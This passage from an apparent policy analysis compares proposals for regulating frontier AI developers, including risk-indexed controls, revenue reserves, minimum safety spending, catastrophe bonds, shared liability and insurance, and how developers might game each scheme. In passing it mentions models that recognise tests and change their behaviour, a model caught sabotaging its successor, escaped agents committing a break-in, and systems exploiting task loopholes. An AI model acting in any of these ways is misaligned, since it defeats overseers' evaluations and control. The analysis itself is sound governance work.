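Mehta defines autonomy and reach relative to the industry's current leaders, which is a problem here. If every leading developer doubled the autonomy of its models in one quarter, the leading models would still score about 1 and their ECAR would not change. The main part of the index would reflect growth in computing power but not the surge in autonomy, so only the two faster inputs could detect it. A model's score could also fall without any change to the model. If a rival released an agent twice as autonomous as the current leader, Model X's autonomy would drop from 0.70 to 0.35 and its ECAR would halve. Mehta considers this re-anchoring appropriate for a measure of the whole industry. Relative scores do help to rank models against one another, but an absolute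 scale would be a better guide to how much protection the public needs.

Loosening the rules is also harder to justify in AI than in banking. Bank regulators can release the buffer when losses arrive, so that banks can absorb them and keep lending. An AI regulator would have no reason to relax safeguards during an incident. Mehta would relax them when progress slows, but the models would still be as capable as they were at the end of the surge. Mehta argues more persuasively that a scheme that visibly relaxes in calm periods is more likely to survive a change of government than one that only tightens.

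### Chatwell's financial reserve

Chatwell compares frontier developers to bank trading desks before the 2008 financial crisis. New laws then gave banks' risk managers more power over traders, partly by requiring banks to hold more capital and making senior managers personally accountable. AI developers also employ safety researchers, but pay them in cash and company stock, so the researchers have a financial stake in the growth they are supposed to restrain. Chatwell thinks a reserve that rises with the risk of misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend) would give everyone at the company a reason to take that risk seriously.

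The reserve would be a share of token revenue, the money that customers pay for a model's output. The share would depend partly on how much of that output is formally verified, meaning that someone has proved it meets a written specification. The last column applies Chatwell's illustrative percentages to a developer with $10 billion of token revenue a year:

| Type of model | Formal verification | Reserve | On $10 billion |
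|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised, with limits on what it can do | Over 80% of outputs | 1–3% | $100–300 million |
| General frontier model that has passed outside testing | Partial | 5–10% | $500 million–1 billion |
| Highly capable model whose reasoning nobody can verify | Little or none | 20–35% or more | $2–3.5 billion or more |

A developer that moved all its revenue from the highest tier to the middle one would free at least $1 billion. Chatwell expects investors to do much of the enforcement, because they would pay less for a company that had to lock up more of its income. Chatwell thinks developers would still race each other but would spend longer assessing their models before release. An alternative would put the cost on the companies that buy AI, which would then prefer safer suppliers.

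Chatwell also predicts that as a risky model's capabilities increased, its reserve would grow faster than its revenue. Under fixed percentages, the two grow at the same rate within a tier, so the reserve grows faster than revenue only when the model moves into a higher tier.

A bank-style capital requirement would not ensure that a developer had cash ready for a disaster. Bank capital does not have to be held in cash, so a developer funded mostly by its shareholders could easily meet the requirement after spending all their money on chips. To have cash ready, it would have to keep a reserve in bank deposits or government bonds, and a rule requiring that would be closer to a compulsory savings account than to a capital ratio.

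### Money or safeguards

The two schemes treat Model X very differently. Customers do not pay for it, so Chatwell's reserve for it would be zero, however dangerous it was. Mehta would cut it off from the code pipeline. The same gap affects any powerful model that a developer gives away. Revenue measures how much a model sells, and a model can do great harm without selling at all. (Setting a minimum share of spending for safety, another proposal, would at least avoid this dependence on sales.)

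Chatwell's approach lets developers find the cheapest way to reduce risk, and it raises money that could pay for damage, which Mehta's controls would not. But a developer could pay into Chatwell's reserve and keep running the dangerous model. If money cannot repair a harm, it makes more sense to remove the model's access than to charge for it. Chatwell agrees that the non-financial risks matter more, but defends the reserve as probably the only means policymakers have of putting pressure on developers.

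Either scheme would give developers a strong reason to make their models look safer than they are, a temptation banks have faced for two decades.

### How banks lowered their measured risk

The international rules of 2004 let banks use their own models to estimate risk if their regulator approved. A bank estimated the chance that each borrower would default, and a formula turned that estimate into a risk weight. Regulators hoped this would match capital more closely to risk, since banks know more about their borrowers than officials do. But a lower estimate also meant a lower capital requirement.

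*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) tests whether banks' incentives affected the risks they reported. Large banks often share a single loan, so the paper compares what different banks reported about the same borrower at the same time. Its data cover 15 banks and nearly 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a low estimate, reported lower chances of default. The difference was as large as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33%.

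Greater optimism at these banks seems unlikely to explain the pattern, which remained after Plosser and Santos accounted for each bank's lasting characteristics, including its attitude to risk. The pattern was also stronger for private companies, whose finances are harder for outsiders to check. The interest rates that the weaker banks charged also tracked their estimates less closely, whereas a bank that believed its estimates would presumably have used them to set its rates.

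Similarly, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) found in *The limits of model-based regulation* that German banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they gained more from it. In an earlier version, they estimated that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks' models had predicted. Large banks gained at the expense of small ones.

However, Stefan Ingves, then chair of the Basel Committee, attributed most of the variation between banks to real differences in risk rather than gaming, according to Banking Day's *Basel Committee moves to reduce variability in measurement of risk-weighted assets*. But he also said that two banks with identical assets could report capital ratios of 8% and 12%, a large gap when the required minimum is 8%.

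The Basel Committee responded with an "output floor". A bank must calculate its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own approved models and once with standard weights. It must use its own figure or 72.5% of the standard one, whichever is higher. In the Basel Committee's example, a bank's models give 76 and the standard weights give 140. Since 72.5% of 140 is 101.5, the bank has to use 101.5, and its minimum capital, at 8% of risk-weighted assets, rises from about 6.1 to 8.1. Banks can still benefit from their own models, but those models can't reduce risk-weighted assets to more than 27.5% below the standard figure.

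The Basel Committee allowed the floor to be phased in, from 50% in 2023 to 72.5% in January 2028. Countries have moved at different speeds, and Britain plans to begin in January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025).

US regulators want to go further. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would abolish the "advanced approaches", which rely on banks' internal models (Covington, *Banking Agencies Propose Wide-Ranging Capital Reforms*, 2026). The largest banks would instead use a detailed but mostly standard formula. They could still use their own models for trading risk, with a standard method as a fallback. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that the Fed was preparing to finalise the rules on December 1.

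### Whether AI scores would hold up better

Mehta considers gaming the scheme's most important structural weakness and borrows three defences from banking. Officials would write standard tables for autonomy and reach, so that any trained evaluator would give the same model the same score. Developers would publish both their own ECAR and the standard one, which would expose large differences. Outside auditors could check the scores, with penalties for serious misreporting.

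Suppose Model X's developer claimed an autonomy of 0.50 and a reach of 0.08, for an ECAR of 1.2 × 10^25. If the standard table gave 0.70 and 0.15, the standard figure would be 3.15 × 10^25, and a floor of 72.5% of that figure would raise the developer's score to about 2.3 × 10^25. The floor limits how much a developer can gain from low estimates, but only if the table is roughly right. Standard weights for loans are based on decades of defaults, but nobody has comparable data on how much more dangerous a model becomes when it gets a lasting memory.

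Computing power is the hardest of the inputs to fake, because training a frontier model leaves records of chips, electricity and payments. Developers could still argue about what to count. "Effective" computing power normally adjusts for better training methods, and Mehta does not explain how to calculate the adjustment. A developer could also use a large model to train a smaller one that inherits much of its ability, then report only the computing power used to train the smaller one.

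Autonomy and reach would be much easier to manipulate. Like a bank's estimate of default, they depend on judgement, and a small change in either directly affects the requirement. A developer could also split Model X into two slightly different versions, one for the 400 researchers and one for the code pipeline, and claim a lower reach for each. To prevent this, officials would have to add up the reach of related models.

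Weighted hours are harder to game because outsiders' time counts for more. But a developer willing to use the extra staff time could still avoid outside scrutiny. Model X needs 412 more weighted hours, which the national institute could supply in 412 hours of work if it had full access to the model. The developer's own staff would need about 1,370 hours, which ten people could finish in three and a half weeks. Requiring a fixed share of the hours to come from independent testers would stop a developer from relying on its own staff alone. Mehta would also discount hours spent repeating old attacks, which helps, but an hour that uncovers a serious flaw would still count the same as one that finds nothing.

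The robustness score is the most vulnerable. If the tests stay the same, a developer can train its model to pass them without making it safer in other situations. A model that refused almost everything might also score well. Some models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, a problem that does not arise when regulators assess a bank's loans. Mehta cites this problem as a reason to favour independent testers with deep access. Secret tests that change often would also help, although developers would then find it harder to know what officials expected.

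Mehta argues that the measures protect one another, because a developer that cut testing to save money would face stricter controls. This is true only within a tier. The minimums of 1,000 hours and 0.75 apply to models in the top tier, which is defined by ECAR, so a developer that argued successfully for an ECAR below 5 × 10^25 would escape both. ECAR therefore needs the strongest protection, although two of its three components are matters of judgement.

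Developers would put even more direct pressure on Chatwell's tiers, since a different classification could be worth billions of dollars. Chatwell wants independent researchers to check the measurements, and accepts that formal verification alone does not show that a model is aligned. A developer could raise its share of verified outputs by answering many simple arithmetic questions, which would have no effect on its dangerous outputs. A proof also shows only that an output meets its specification, and malicious software can do that too.

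Underreported risk would be harder to catch in AI than it was in banking. Economists caught the banks by comparing different banks' ratings of the same loan, and by checking which estimates had been too low once enough loans had defaulted. A frontier model has only one developer, and the most serious harms are rare, so a score that understates the risk could go unchallenged for years. To allow similar comparisons, regulators could have two outside teams score the same model separately, then investigate any large difference. They could also have outsiders set the initial score, so that a developer would have to produce evidence for a lower one.

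## The case for a minimum share of spending on safety

Mehta's and Chatwell's schemes both require someone to judge how risky a model is. A simpler proposal would make every frontier developer devote a minimum share of its resources to safety, whatever its models can do. Officials would only have to check how each developer used its money or computing power.

### The one-third proposal and OpenAI's pledge

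In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The 25 researchers estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety. They wanted the money to go to problems such as making models honest, predicting how they behave in new situations, understanding their inner workings and testing them for dangerous abilities. The version published in *Science* in May 2024 kept the request. The paper did not propose making this spending a legal requirement, though it did recommend other legal duties, such as outside audits and liability for harm.

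In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later it disbanded the Superalignment team, which was supposed to lead the work. Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never kept the promise and had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

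Nothing bound OpenAI to its pledge, which is an argument for a legal requirement. But the pledge was also vague. According to Quartz, one of Fortune's sources said OpenAI had not made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The pledge also covered only the chips OpenAI had "to date". If a company promises a fifth of its current chips and its total then grows tenfold, the promised chips make up only 2% of what it has.

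### What developers spend now

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic classified the work itself, and one week may not be typical. It also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not show the whole effort, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026). *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company and verify such figures.

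Outsiders have little other evidence of how much developers spend on safety. Epoch AI, a research group, divides the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, but doesn't list safety separately. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to sort the companies' publications by title, so it measures what they publish rather than what they spend. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) concludes from a rough count of staff that the people working on safety at these companies might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

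### Proposals for a compulsory share

The most detailed proposal is *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the AI Futures Project, a research group. It would require developers to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research or donate that share to outside safety non-profits. The minimum would start at about 5% and rise to perhaps 25%. Developers would also have to use about 70% of their compute to serve customers.

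ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, would instead tie the share to progress. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's test results into one score, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% comes from nuclear plants, where safety often takes 20–30% of construction costs.

A California bill would instead cap the share of compute that the five fastest-moving developers can use for AI that improves itself, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*. Developers would file monthly reports for independent verification, and a state office would adjust the caps every quarter. But a developer could obey the cap by moving all the freed compute to serving customers and none to safety.

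These percentages are hard to compare because they are shares of different totals. A third of research spending could leave two thirds for making models more capable. The AI Futures Project's full proposal allocates 70% of all compute to customers, 25% to safety and 5% to capability research, so safety gets five times as much as capability research. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute. If research took 73% of a developer's compute, 6% of it would be about 4% of the total, close to the proposed starting point. None of the figures is based on evidence about how much safety research is enough.

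### Why a common ratio might help

Suppose two rivals each have a research budget of $10 billion. One spends 30% of it on safety and the other 5%, which leaves $7 billion and $9.5 billion for capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the pace of progress as rising with the square root of the compute that goes into it. If compute follows spending, the careful developer advances about 14% more slowly than its rival. A 30% rule for both would leave each with $7 billion, and neither would lose ground to the other by being careful. (Both could still lose ground to a developer in a country without the rule.)

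A ratio also gives officials less room to play favourites than open-ended supervisory powers would. The AI Futures Project, which would prefer limits on assessed risk if governments could run them well, concedes that compute rules are harder to use against a company the government dislikes. It also worries that a limit on near-term risk would give developers little reason to fund long-term research, which a minimum share would support directly.

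In Gan's model, fixing the percentage before anyone knows which safety methods work is only a small disadvantage. Gan starts with a developer that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers, and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety, mostly in the early months, cuts the chance to 51%. If the starting chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. These numbers follow from assumed risks, so they are weak evidence about how much a real rule would achieve. Gan's more useful finding is that the disadvantage of a fixed share can become much larger if safety work also advances capabilities.

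In Gan's model, safety spending is also most valuable early, because knowledge gained early protects against every later danger. That counts against the AI Futures Project's proposal to start the minimum at 5%. The project wants a low start to limit the harm if developers cheated by spending the whole share on capabilities, and it would raise the minimum only once the system was producing real safety progress.

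### Why it is not a capital ratio

A bank's capital absorbs losses before its depositors do, even if the managers made foolish loans. But if a developer spends $3 billion on safety research and its model then causes $1 billion of damage, the $3 billion cannot cover the damage because it has already gone on salaries and chips. The research helps only if it makes harm less likely, and Bengio and colleagues did not know whether technical work could solve the main problems in time.

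Safety research can still have lasting benefits. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that grows with effort and reduces all later danger. But a company's accounts don't show the size of that stock, and two developers with equal budgets may learn very different amounts. A closer banking comparison would be a rule that every bank spend a set share of its budget on risk managers, which might prevent some bad loans but would not cover the losses from any that were made.

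A simple ratio also ignores what a developer does with its models. Required spending stays the same whether the developer increases the danger by giving an existing model control of more of the company's systems or withdraws a model after catching it sabotaging its successor. ptd's version would at least respond to rising capability.

### Reaching 30% without doing anything new

Suppose a law requires developers to spend 30% of their research budgets on safety. A developer with a $10 billion budget currently reports $600 million, or 6%. Its lawyers look through the rest of the budget:

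| Existing work | Annual cost | Reason to call it safety |
|---|---|---|
| Declared safety research | $600 million | Already counted |
| Training models to follow instructions | $900 million | A model that ignores instructions is dangerous |
| Reducing factual errors | $600 million | Users may act on false advice |
| Protecting the company's computers | $500 million | Thieves could misuse a stolen model |
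| Filters against abusive requests | $400 million | They prevent some misuse |
| Total | $3 billion | |

The developer now meets the 30% requirement without any engineer having changed jobs. Each of the reasons is at least arguable, because honesty and reliable behaviour were both on Bengio and colleagues' list of research that needed more money.

Falling costs can weaken the requirement even when developers classify their spending honestly. Suppose a developer must devote at least 30% of its research budget to safety, and spends $7 billion on capability research and $3 billion on safety. A new training method then lets it build the same models for half the price, which cuts capability research to $3.5 billion. The developer can now cut safety spending to $1.5 billion, which is 30% of the new $5 billion total, although its models are as dangerous as before. Some safety experiments would also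 get cheaper, but researchers' salaries would not fall. In practice, the developer might spend the savings on a larger model, which would bring required safety spending back to $3 billion but also increase the danger.

### Research that does both

Much of the difficulty comes from work that makes a model both safer and easier to sell, such as a method that stops it from stating guesses as fact. Gan's exception applies directly to this kind of work, which the developer would probably have paid for anyway.

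A strict definition of safety research could exclude work that also improves capabilities. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count all such work as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much as capability research rather than too little, because companies will redescribe their projects to escape a limit. Both definitions suit a cap on capability research better than a minimum for safety. Under a minimum, a strict definition would push developers towards research with no use in their products, even though some of the best safety work makes products behave better.

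To discourage mislabelling, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring developers to publish the results and most of the code from any work that counts towards the safety minimum. A developer could still label capability research as safety, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. In the 30% example, the developer would probably stop counting its $900 million of instruction training as safety spending rather than show rivals how it works.

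Publication has drawbacks too. Developers might keep their newest code out of safety experiments to prevent leaks, and they would then learn less about their newest models from the research. Some findings, such as the best ways to get a model to help with a biological weapon, would be dangerous to publish. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions, but those auditors would still have to make some of the judgements that publication was meant to avoid.

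### Auditing compute instead of money

Setting the minimum as a share of compute avoids some of the accounting problems. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. A compute ratio also solves most of the problem of cheaper training, because the chips that a better method frees still belong to the developer and count in the total.

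Dean and Larsen describe how an audit could work. The developer logs every job on its chips, with the person responsible, the type of chip, the hours used, and the code and data involved. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, then uses AI and human reviewers to classify each job. Perhaps every two weeks, it publishes the totals, along with descriptions of about 30 projects outside capability research. It picks these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be chosen. An independent auditor verifies the whole report.

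Random sampling would catch false descriptions fairly well. If 10% of the compute in the sampled category really went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. Sampling would be less effective against the relabelling described above. If compute were distributed in the same proportions as spending, about 24 of the 30 sampled projects would be relabelled work. Their descriptions would all be accurate, so the auditor would still need a definition that excluded them in order to reject them.

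The auditor would also have to find any chips the developer did not report. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could do forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors. Dean and Larsen think extra checks could hold the error to about 6%, even against companies trying to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would exceed the 5% starting minimum but be tolerable for a minimum of 25%.

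Compute is also a poor measure of work that depends mainly on people. A developer with too few good experiments could meet a 25% minimum by running pointless ones. It could hire more safety researchers instead, but their salaries would not count toward the minimum. A law could set separate minimums for compute and staff, or let developers donate the compute to outside researchers, as the AI Futures Project suggests.

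### Tax credits and other subsidies

A government could pay for safety research instead of requiring it. Suppose it offered a 20% tax credit and a developer raised its safety spending from $600 million to $700 million. The credit would cost $140 million and produce only $100 million of extra research. A credit on the increase alone would cost only $20 million. But a developer that relabelled $2.4 billion of existing work as safety research would collect $480 million without doing any more research. Relabelling would also make a mandate useless, but the government would not be paying for it.

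A credit would also leave most of the competitive penalty in place, since a careful developer would still pay 80 cents of every extra dollar it spent on safety. An ordinary credit might not help at all for years, because a company with no taxable profit gains nothing from it immediately. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's optimistic projection for 2025 was a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. The government would have to pay the credit in cash for it to help such a company sooner.

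Other subsidies avoid some of these problems. Bengio and colleagues suggested prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy something that does not exist yet. Both pay for results, so it matters less what a developer labels as safety spending, but the funder has to specify the result in advance. IFP, a think tank, proposed incentives to shift resources into safety research or wider use of AI, but only after automated AI research passes a risk threshold.

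Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. If independent bodies spent the money, developers could not claim it by relabeling their own projects as safety research. The funded researchers would still need access to frontier models, which a tax alone would not oblige developers to provide.

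## The case for bonds, shared liability and compulsory insurance

A safety budget cannot compensate victims, so other proposals would arrange in advance for investors, rival developers, insurers or the government to pay them. Supporters of these proposals care at least as much about prevention. If cover costs more for a developer whose models look dangerous, the developer has a reason to make them safer.

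### The judgment-proof problem

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful, but only up to the value of what it owns. A company that could cause more harm than it can pay for is called judgment-proof, and liability only partly deters it.

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion a year. The developer can't lose more than it is worth, so it expects to pay only 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, and outsiders bear the other $45 billion. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $25 billion a year to society but only $2.5 billion to the developer. If the precaution cost $10 billion, a developer that cared only about money would refuse it.

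Suppose the law requires the developer to arrange a $100 billion bond to pay victims, on top of its own assets. The effect on the developer's incentives depends on how much investors charge, which for disasters is usually several times the expected loss. The table is based on the assumption that this charge falls in proportion to the risk.

| Arrangement | Victims receive | Developer's yearly gain from halving the risk |
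|---|---|---|
| No bond | $500 billion (10%) | $2.5 billion |
| Bond priced at the expected loss | $600 billion (12%) | $3 billion |
| Bond priced at 5–7 times the expected loss | $600 billion (12%) | $5–6 billion |
| Developer able to pay for everything | $5 trillion (100%) | $25 billion |

At realistic prices the bond roughly doubles the incentive to be careful, but the developer would still refuse the $10 billion precaution.

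Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doubts that the main problem is developers' inability to pay for the harm they cause. Trout estimates that any one company could buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a bill of that size, though many start-ups could not. Trout thinks the race for market share, overconfident founders and the temptation to leave safety research to rivals matter more. Even the largest companies, however, would struggle to pay a bill in the trillions.

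Trout also guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much the same if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. If that is right, it is a problem for all of these proposals, because founders who are indifferent to such sums may not respond to higher premiums either. They might still change their practices if an insurer refused to cover them otherwise.

### Catastrophe bonds

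Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell bonds to hedge funds and similar investors and hold their money in safe assets as collateral. The developer would pay the investors a yearly fee, called the coupon. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the entity would release some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage. Otherwise, the investors would eventually get their money back. Because the money is set aside in advance, victims wouldn't have to rely on an insurer's ability to pay.

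The coupon follows a formula:

> Coupon = expected loss + (expected loss × risk multiple)

Risk multiples on past catastrophe bonds have been roughly 2 to 5. AI Frontiers assumes an expected annual loss of 2% of the collateral and, because AI risk is so uncertain, a multiple of 4 to 6. That gives a coupon of 10–14%. Five developers each paying $10 million a year would support about $350–500 million of collateral. The market might grow to $3–5 billion within years, especially if governments made a minimum amount of cover a condition of a developer's licence. Even then it would be far too small for the $100 billion bond in the example.

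An independent Catastrophic Risk Index would score each developer's safety practices, and developers with worse scores would pay a surcharge. But if a developer's coupon is $10 million a year, halving it saves $5 million, which is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. At this size, the audits and public scores that investors would demand are probably more valuable than the price signal.

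The bond also needs a precise trigger, and each of the main options has a drawback:

- a court award is accurate, but victims may wait years for it;
- a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, allows quick payment but may not indicate a catastrophe;
- a threshold for AI losses across the whole industry avoids arguments about who was responsible, but makes careful developers share the cost of careless ones.

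*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) says that such bonds have not yet appeared partly because there is no AI-specific trigger. The break-in by OpenAI's escaped agents might have set off a trigger based on measurable events, even if the damage was nowhere near catastrophic. A narrower trigger might miss a catastrophe that took an unexpected form. AI Frontiers suggests setting the money aside when a technical failure occurs and paying it out once a court confirms liability. This would prevent mistaken payments, but victims would again have to wait for the court.

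Investors may also be reluctant to buy the bonds, because an AI catastrophe would probably cause AI shares to fall just as bondholders lost their collateral, whereas a hurricane has little effect on share prices. They could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. AI Frontiers argues that a failure to sell the bonds would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. It might instead mean that investors could not understand the trigger. If cover were a condition of the licence, the developer would have to stop work in either case.

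### AI risk bonds for present-day systems

A related proposal, the AI risk bond, covers misbehaviour by current systems, such as exploiting a loophole in a task or repeatedly stating falsehoods with confidence. Each developer would write its own trigger for the bond, because an official list of triggers would soon be out of date. Accredited auditors would rate the trigger and the developer's risk management.

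A simple model shows how risk would affect the developer's costs. Investors can buy a safe asset that returns r, or a bond that returns R unless the trigger occurs, in which case they lose everything. Competition between investors pushes R to the point where the two are equally attractive:

> (1 − p) × u(R) = u(r)

Here p is the chance that the trigger occurs, and u measures how much investors value a return, with each extra dollar worth less to them than the one before. If u(x) is 1 − e^(−x) and the safe asset pays 4%, the bond must pay about 8% when p is 2%, and about 14% when p is 5%. A developer can therefore save money by making harm less likely, or by disclosing enough to convince investors that very bad outcomes are unlikely.

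A developer can also lower p by writing a trigger that almost nothing would satisfy. The proposal relies on investors to punish weak triggers by demanding a higher return. They might well do so if a trigger were vague, because they wouldn't know when they might lose their money. But a clear, very narrow trigger suits investors, since they would almost never have to pay the victims. To prevent this, a regulator would have to set minimum triggers, which would bring back some of the official list that the proposal is meant to avoid.

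### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the harm, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. A formula would set their shares, much as the FDIC uses one to charge banks for deposit insurance. Its inputs might include computing power, model size and revenue from AI products. Suppose a developer causes $800 billion of harm and can pay $500 billion. Four rivals with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the remaining firms' combined risk would split the other $300 billion, owing $120 billion, $90 billion, $60 billion and $30 billion.

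Shared liability would make far more money available for claims than the early bond market could, and nobody would have to price the risk in advance. It might also make a developer less careful, since its rivals would pay part of the bill. Friedman would limit this by making the responsible developer exhaust its own assets first. But bankruptcy could interrupt valuable safety work or transfer the company's technology to a less scrupulous buyer. Friedman therefore also considers having rivals pay above a fixed dollar threshold, or letting officials decide when they pay, with the developer repaying them over time.

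The formula is a weaker part of the plan. Friedman wants safer developers to owe less, but the formula uses computing power and revenue, which mostly measure size. A developer that doubled its safety testing would owe the same as before. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) similarly criticizes the fees that the US government once charged nuclear plants for indemnity. The fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so running the plant more carefully did not reduce them.

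Friedman also expects developers to monitor one another, share safety tools and agree on outside audits, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary. It is hard to see how they would monitor the riskiest work. A developer can test a rival's public model but not the models the rival uses internally, and the rival would not want to show its code. Outside auditors could solve part of this problem.

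The closest precedent is discouraging. In 1975 Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act, the law on liability for nuclear accidents, so that all US nuclear operators would share the cost of a major accident at any one plant. Trout notes that the operators still did not create a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) or an effective body to police themselves until after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The possibility of having to pay for another operator's accident was apparently not enough to make them do either.

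Friedman acknowledges that the scheme would also have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) make the same point about insurance. Liability would need separate legislation in many places. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's SB 53, for instance, does not focus on who pays for harm.

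### Compulsory insurance

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining private and public money in three tiers. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses.

The Price-Anderson Act has three tiers too, although its industry tier is for large accidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the first tier, from insurers, at about $500 million and the second, from all nuclear operators together, at about $13 billion. The government covers the third. Applied to AI with the same limits, the tiers would divide losses as follows:

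| Total loss | Insurers | Industry | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | None |
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $13 billion | $36.5 billion |
| $5 trillion | $0.5 billion | $13 billion | About $4,987 billion |

The private tiers would handle the smallest of these disasters well, but the government would bear 99.7% of the loss from the largest. Developers would therefore have little financial reason to prevent the largest disaster unless the government charged them for that coverage.

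Trout would require only a few frontier developers to buy insurance. The policies would cover only specified catastrophes, with a coverage limit of at least $2 billion, and could not contain the usual exclusions for biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would do little to restrain them.

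Insurers told Trout they might charge 6–10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. Trout expects most to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. The government could therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if developers did not form one. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, so a discount would matter more than it would with the first catastrophe bonds.

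The obvious objection to compulsory insurance is that insurers have almost no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that generative AI fails three of the industry's nine standard tests of insurability and strains five more.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had such records. In Weil's view, insurers need only a price at which they are willing to offer coverage, and they can charge extra for uncertainty. Weil proposes that they assess a model's training compute, test results and range of uses, and reassess the developer whenever it begins a major new training run.

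Insurers have sometimes estimated the risk of rare accidents well. Trout describes a 1981 study that used nuclear premiums to work out how often insurers expected serious reactor damage. They expected it about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government-commissioned report estimated once in every 20,000 years. Later accident data supported the insurers' estimate.

Insurers did much worse at pricing terrorism, which they typically covered at no extra charge before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers can price dangers they have thought about, even with little data, but not dangers they have overlooked. AI probably poses both kinds, and Trout would require insurers to search for new ones.

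### A government fee set by surveying experts

Trout proposed in 2024 that the government indemnify developers for disasters too large for private insurance and charge them a compulsory fee for each large training run. Officials would estimate how much damage various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a regular survey how likely each disaster was.

In principle, this fee could close the whole gap in the opening example. If the surveyed experts put the risk from a training run at 1% and officials put the damage at $5 trillion, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $50 billion. The developer would pay before the run, so it could not escape the cost by going bankrupt afterwards. But the incentive depends on the accuracy of the estimate. If the experts put the risk at 0.1% instead, the fee would be only $5 billion.

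Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum to encourage honest answers. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. If the experts predict that 15% of them will put the risk above 1%, and 30% do, that 30% earn a reward. In theory, an expert who believes that enough of the others are honest does best by answering honestly.

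A developer would still want to understate its own risk, so Trout suggests ignoring its answers when calculating its own fee. The developer could then gain by exaggerating its rivals' risks. Making independent experts the large majority of respondents would limit both problems. A harder problem is that the method rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so if nobody knows the chance of a disaster, the survey will only collect honest guesses.

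The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they found most useful, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors.

### Whether insurers make their clients safer

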